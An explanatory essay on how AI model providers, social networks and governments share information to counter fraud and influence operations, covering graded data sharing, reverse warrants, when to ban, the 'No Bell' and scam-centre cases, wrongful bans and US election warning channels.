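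Competition law limits what rivals may do with one another's information. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements that restrain competition. Neither bans cooperation against fraud as such, but matching records could reveal commercially useful information. For example, sales teams could use a count of the customers two model providers have in common, even without names. The companies can reduce this risk by matching only suspects, keeping the results within their investigation teams and excluding prices and business plans.

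### A graded scheme for sharing

These technical and legal limits suggest that companies should start by sharing information that doesn't identify anyone and exchange personal data only when a case requires it.

| Step | What the companies exchange | When to use it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Methods | How a scam or jailbreak works | Routinely | Remove names and personal details |
| 2. Content indicators | Web addresses, file hashes, distinctive public text | After a person confirms the misuse | Expiry dates and a way to correct errors |
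| 3. Private count | The number of suspects on both lists | To decide whether a joint investigation is worthwhile | Quotas, and random noise in the count |
| 4. Private matching | The identifiers that both lists contain | When content indicators can't connect the accounts | Human-reviewed lists, quotas and audits |
| 5. Limited account records | A few details of a matched account, such as when it opened | When a match is important but ambiguous | A written reason, and a check of the law |
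| 6. Named account and its contents | Identity, prompts and messages, normally for the police | When a criminal case needs them | A warrant or equivalent |

In the Ostrey Capital case, the provider could first tell platforms that scammers are generating conversations among several invented investors. This would help a platform decide what to look for without identifying a suspect. If the social network then shared the firm's web address, the provider might find the prompt where the fraudster pasted it. Each company could investigate the account on its own service without needing the email address the other holds.

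If he had never shown the model his website, the companies could match the suspects on both lists. They might find the same phone number but disagree about what it means, because the provider sees a man writing about investments and the network sees a new advertiser. At step 5, they could compare when the two accounts were opened and whether both used the same device. His conversations about his mother's illness would not help, so the provider would have no reason to send them.

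This order has exceptions. A provider that finds a credible plan for a shooting should not wait for a private count before it calls the police, and US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC whether or not other companies have matching records. Some cases also don't have to reach the last step. If the two companies can each confirm the scam and close the accounts on their own services, they may never need to learn the fraudster's name.

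Step 6 already happens. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2025) describes an investigation into dark web sites that hosted CSAM. A man who allegedly ran the sites told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT and some of the replies. The government obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to provide information about whoever had entered those prompts. OpenAI's published policy is to disclose users' content to the police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Pfefferkorn calls xAI's policy more ambiguous because it also mentions subpoenas.

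That warrant sought one person's account, but OpenAI could find it only by searching for what he had typed. Pfefferkorn points out that the same kind of search could list everyone who had entered a particular prompt. A warrant for such a list is a reverse warrant, which starts with an action and is used to identify whoever did it. A search for "how do I write an investment advert" would return the fraudster along with thousands of honest people.

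Police have used reverse warrants heavily before. After Google began complying with demands for data on everyone whose phone had been near a certain place, these demands grew to more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. Model providers need to keep some ability to search prompts because output lookup depends on it, but they can delete old logs on schedule, restrict who may run a search across all users, and challenge any warrant that doesn't identify a particular account or a very distinctive prompt.

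## Coordinating bans and removals

Once the model provider and the social network have both confirmed that Ostrey Capital is a scam, either can ban the fraudster within minutes. If only the social network bans him, he learns he has been caught while he still has his account with the provider, his website and his WhatsApp group. He can delete his conversations, change his phone number and move the retired teacher to another app before the provider has finished investigating. But if both companies wait, the teacher may send another deposit.

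### Ban now or keep watching

Suppose he belongs to a gang with 20 accounts on the social network, each of which takes $250 a day from victims. The network has identified four of them. If it bans those four today, the gang changes its devices, and the other 16 accounts run for another 30 days before anyone finds them:

16 × $250 × 30 = $120,000

If the network watches for a week instead, all 20 accounts keep running and victims lose $35,000. If the week exposes the other 16 accounts, the network bans all 20 and the losses stop. Otherwise it bans the same four accounts a week late, and the gang still takes the $120,000. On average, waiting costs victims less only if the chance of exposing the other 16 is more than about 29 percent (35,000 ÷ 120,000).

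Investigators seldom know that chance and may overestimate it because the next clue seems close. The average also doesn't show who is harmed. The teacher might lose her savings during the week of watching, while the benefit goes to people the gang hasn't contacted yet. Companies should therefore set a deadline before they start watching, and they shouldn't wait at all when someone is abusing a child or planning an attack. They can also limit the harm while they wait. The social network could hold the gang's new advertisements in a review queue, which happens to honest advertisers too, and a bank could question large transfers.

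The companies have other choices to make as well. These defaults seem reasonable for most frauds and influence operations:

| Choice | Usual answer | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates first | The company that found the lead | A company about to lose records saves them immediately |
| Whether to act together | Agree on a day, with each company deciding under its own rules | Nobody waits past the deadline for a company that can't confirm the misuse |
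| What evidence to save | Prompts, outputs, posts, payments and account histories of the suspects | Abuse images, which need special storage and reporting |
| When to tell victims | Before the bans if they are still paying, otherwise soon after | A short delay if a warning would put someone in danger |
| When to tell the public | After the bans, leaving out detection methods | Earlier if people need the warning to protect themselves |

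The provider is badly placed to warn the teacher. It knows of her only because the fraudster pasted in her messages, and she has no reason to trust an email from an AI company she has never used. Scammers also send false offers of help. OpenAI found that the network of fake law firms that targeted fraud victims was linked to a website posing as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the "file a complaint" button led to a Telegram account. The teacher is more likely to believe her own bank. She might still confront Martin Hale and alert him, which is a reason to time the bank's call and the bans close together.

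### "No Bell"

"No Bell" is OpenAI's name for an operation that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States in material for African readers. The name comes from an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

OpenAI learned of the case through a lead from Meta. It found a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted Russian-language instructions and detailed feedback from a manager. Some of the account's output appeared on Facebook Pages posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. The Pages' public histories showed that "Kenya Watchtower" had previously been called "Farmtown5", and that a few Pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. A Ukrainian location is odd for an operation that attacked Ukraine,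 but the administrator there might be a freelancer or an account that came with a second-hand Page.

Meta banned the Pages and OpenAI banned the account. OpenAI doesn't give the dates or order of the bans, so it's unclear whether acting together helped. The case does show why investigators should save evidence before a removal. OpenAI published the name history and administrator locations of Pages it had examined, but it reports finding only references to other Pages, aimed at Zambia and Namibia, that were already gone.

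The bans also left the operation's long articles online, because African news websites had published them. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he existed. Norway's national research database had no record of him, and his photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. An editor might have noticed that one article on a Ghanaian site was garbled because somebody had removed the dashes from ChatGPT's text.

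The bans ended the less successful part of the operation, since one of the Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. Neither OpenAI nor Meta can withdraw an article from someone else's website, but they could send each editor the article's address and the evidence that Godsin is an invented person. A published correction would inform readers better than a silent deletion. Google might also want to know, because the user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini, and another Page used a banner that apparently came from Gemini.

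### A joint operation against scam centres

A much larger operation took place in May 2026, when the US Justice Department's Scam Center Strike Force brought companies and foreign police to Washington for a "Disruption Week". Scam centres are compounds, mostly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where criminal groups defraud people online, often using trafficked workers whom they threaten with violence. Federal investigators gave the companies information about specific targets, according to *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (IRS, 2026). The companies combined this with their own records and voluntarily acted against accounts that broke their terms of service.

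Each company acted against a different part of the business. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) reports that Meta disabled more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups, while Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million, and SpaceX has cut off thousands of Starlink satellite internet terminals. A compound that loses its accounts, money and internet connection at once has a harder time recovering than the "No Bell" user, who lost an easily replaced login.

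In August, Meta wrote that it had removed the 1.4 million accounts and other assets "before and during" the operation, so some of the removals came before the operation week. Meta also says the operation contributed to 63 arrests by Thai police, but the official announcement lists seven arrests in Thailand. The two figures may cover different periods, but neither announcement explains the difference. Even 63 arrests is only about one for every 22,000 assets. The announcements don't give the suspects' roles, and the people typing the messages in these compounds may be prisoners.

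The money frozen, officially $3.8 million, was also small compared with the fraud. Americans reported losing more than $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, which is more than $3.8 million every five hours.

The announcement names Google, Meta and Microsoft among the participants, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Records like the daily reports in the "Date Bait" case could help police tell supervisors apart from forced workers.

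### What comes back

Meta concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". As pressure on the South-East Asian compounds grew, signs of similar activity appeared elsewhere, and Sri Lanka arrested more than a thousand foreigners in connection with cybercrime. This suggests that the gangs moved, but some of the new centres could belong to other groups copying a profitable business.

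Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign, shows how misleading a quiet period can be. Its daily activity on Meta's services stopped suddenly in late January 2026, and in February the campaign would have looked finished. In March it returned with the same tactics to target Hungary before the country's election. By late May it had gone back to targeting France and Germany, but no longer targeted Israel. Meta does not say why the campaign paused, so the operators may have been preparing for Hungary.

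The organisations behind Doppelganger also ran smaller campaigns. One, linked to a Russian company called the Social Design Agency, had ten Facebook accounts, four Instagram accounts and seven Pages, which about 1,300 accounts followed. Meta argues that steady pressure reduces the quality and reach of such operations. That is plausible, but low follower numbers are weak evidence of a decline, because Doppelganger's main campaign had relied on advertisements and never tried to build a following.

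Displacing operators can still protect people if rebuilding takes more effort than blocking. In Taiwan, scammers imitated the parcel-delivery pages of convenience stores and registered slightly altered web addresses as quickly as Meta blocked the old ones. Meta then began checking new registrations for the same pattern, so it could block addresses before anyone used them on its services. It blocked more than 10,000 in all. It also shares blocked addresses with other companies, which makes it harder for the scammers to move the same site to another platform.

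A count of removed accounts can't measure any of this. After a joint takedown, the companies could check after one, three and six months which actors had returned, how long that took and how many people they reached. A provider and a platform would need to do this together, since an operator who returns to Facebook may be using a different model, as happened with "A2Z".

### When a mistake spreads

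Sharing that stops a gang from moving between services can also get an innocent person banned from several of them. Suppose the provider's list of 1,000 suspects includes 20 innocent people, among them the nurse whose phone number the fraudster stole. The provider sends the list to five companies, and each person has accounts with three of them on average. If the companies ban everyone on the list automatically, the 20 innocent people receive 60 wrongful bans. If reviewers catch 80 percent of these errors, 12 wrongful bans remain.

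Reviewers will catch fewer mistakes if they see only a label such as "investment fraud", or if they count the nurse's bans elsewhere as independent evidence when all of them result from one stolen number.

Lantern's two human reviews, one before sharing and one before acting, would help here as well. The reviewers should not have worked on the original case, and they should look for evidence that would clear the person as well as evidence against them. For example, years of normal use from the same phone would suggest that the nurse is real and that somebody else used her number.

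She also needs a notice explaining which rule she supposedly broke, whether another company's information contributed, and how to appeal. Companies sometimes keep notices vague to avoid helping criminals. They can leave out their detection methods, but hiding the accusation mostly hurts honest people, since a fraudster knows from the ban that he has been caught. The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to give reasons for a ban and offer a free appeal.

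A successful appeal can correct the shared indicator too, but only if the provider knows who received it and each recipient records which indicator led to which ban. When the social network reinstates the nurse, it tells the provider, which sends a retraction to the other four companies. They reopen her case and pass the retraction to anyone they had told. They shouldn't reinstate her automatically, because a real fraudster might win one appeal by lying. STIX, the format for describing threats, has a field for marking an entry as revoked, which can stop new matches but won't restore an account that a company has already closed.

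### How warnings about elections broke down

Governments can also provide the lead for a takedown, as they did during Disruption Week. The United States once had similar channels for reporting foreign influence on elections. CNN (2026) reports that after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, the FBI set up a Foreign Influence Task Force of about 30 people, which told Facebook and Twitter what foreign spies were doing on their services. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, also flagged posts with false information about voting, at the urging of election officials from both parties.

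The FBI's tips were about foreign agents, but CISA's could be about lawful posts by Americans. In 2022, Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the federal government, alleging that officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and the laptop of Hunter Biden, the president's son. A district judge restricted officials' contact with platforms in July 2023. That month, federal agencies stopped warning Meta about foreign election threats, though the FBI resumed some contact with platforms in 2024.

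In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the restrictions in *Murthy v. Missouri*. It held, 6–3, that the plaintiffs lacked standing (the right to bring the claim) because they had not adequately shown that the government caused their harm. The court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

Outside researchers were under pressure too. The Stanford Internet Observatory helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting in 2020 and 2022 and flagged some posts to platforms in 2020. The Observatory then faced lawsuits and congressional demands for documents. By mid-2024 its election work had ended and much of its staff had left. Stanford denied it was dismantling the centre and said its child safety work would continue.

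In 2025 the Trump administration closed most of the federal side of this work. It dissolved the FBI task force in February and shut the State Department's centre for countering foreign propaganda in April, after Congress had let the funding expire. In August it announced the closure of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had warned the public about Russian AI-generated videos before the 2024 election. CISA paused its election security work and reassigned its specialists or put them on leave.

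The main argument for these closures is that they protect free speech. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office quotes three dissenting justices who described "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by senior officials. A company may not feel free to refuse a request from a government that regulates it, and a user whose post is removed may never learn that an official complained. The administration also wanted the FBI to spend its resources on more pressing work, and it called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant.

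The security case for government warnings to platforms is that intelligence agencies can learn things no company can see. According to an FBI affidavit that CNN cites, a Russian company held "strategy meetings" with Kremlin officials about covertly influencing American voters. A platform would have seen only the resulting posts. *Interested Parties Memo on Election Security* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, argues that sustained influence operations, rather than altered votes, are the clearest pattern in recent elections. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants the government to alert technology platforms to the campaigns it sees. But the benefit of such warnings is hard to measure because, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* acknowledges, it is very difficult to tell whether a foreign campaign has ever swayed an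 election.

The settlement that ended the lawsuit accommodates both concerns. The parties agreed to it in March 2026, and the judge approved it, according to Particle News. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, CISA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. This restriction lasts ten years but covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. The decree also expressly allows officials to give platforms information that the companies "are free to use as they wish".

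The decree therefore doesn't require agencies to keep quiet about foreign operations. The administration chose to close those units, and it used a similar voluntary exchange against scam centres two months after the settlement. An election channel would need tighter limits because political opinion is protected speech, unlike fraud. Officials could send only account details and evidence of foreign control, record every message and publish the records later. This would answer much of the censorship objection, though companies might still feel pressure from an official who never makes a threat.

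The channels were only partly rebuilt before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The government's annual assessment of worldwide threats left out foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Route Fifty's *Feds assign two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). The government assigned the two officials in May. CISA held a call with state election officials 85 days before the vote, and PBS described the call as one of the agency's first broad outreach efforts. In October, two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees said their access to information had improved under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, according to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026).

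Companies and states still reported getting less federal help, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (2026). Two days before the vote, CNN reported that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016, quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). The New York Times expected CISA to be largely absent on election day, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

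By 9:30 p.m. on election night, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation, according to DiMolfetta's *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because covert operations are often discovered months later and fewer officials were looking for them than before.
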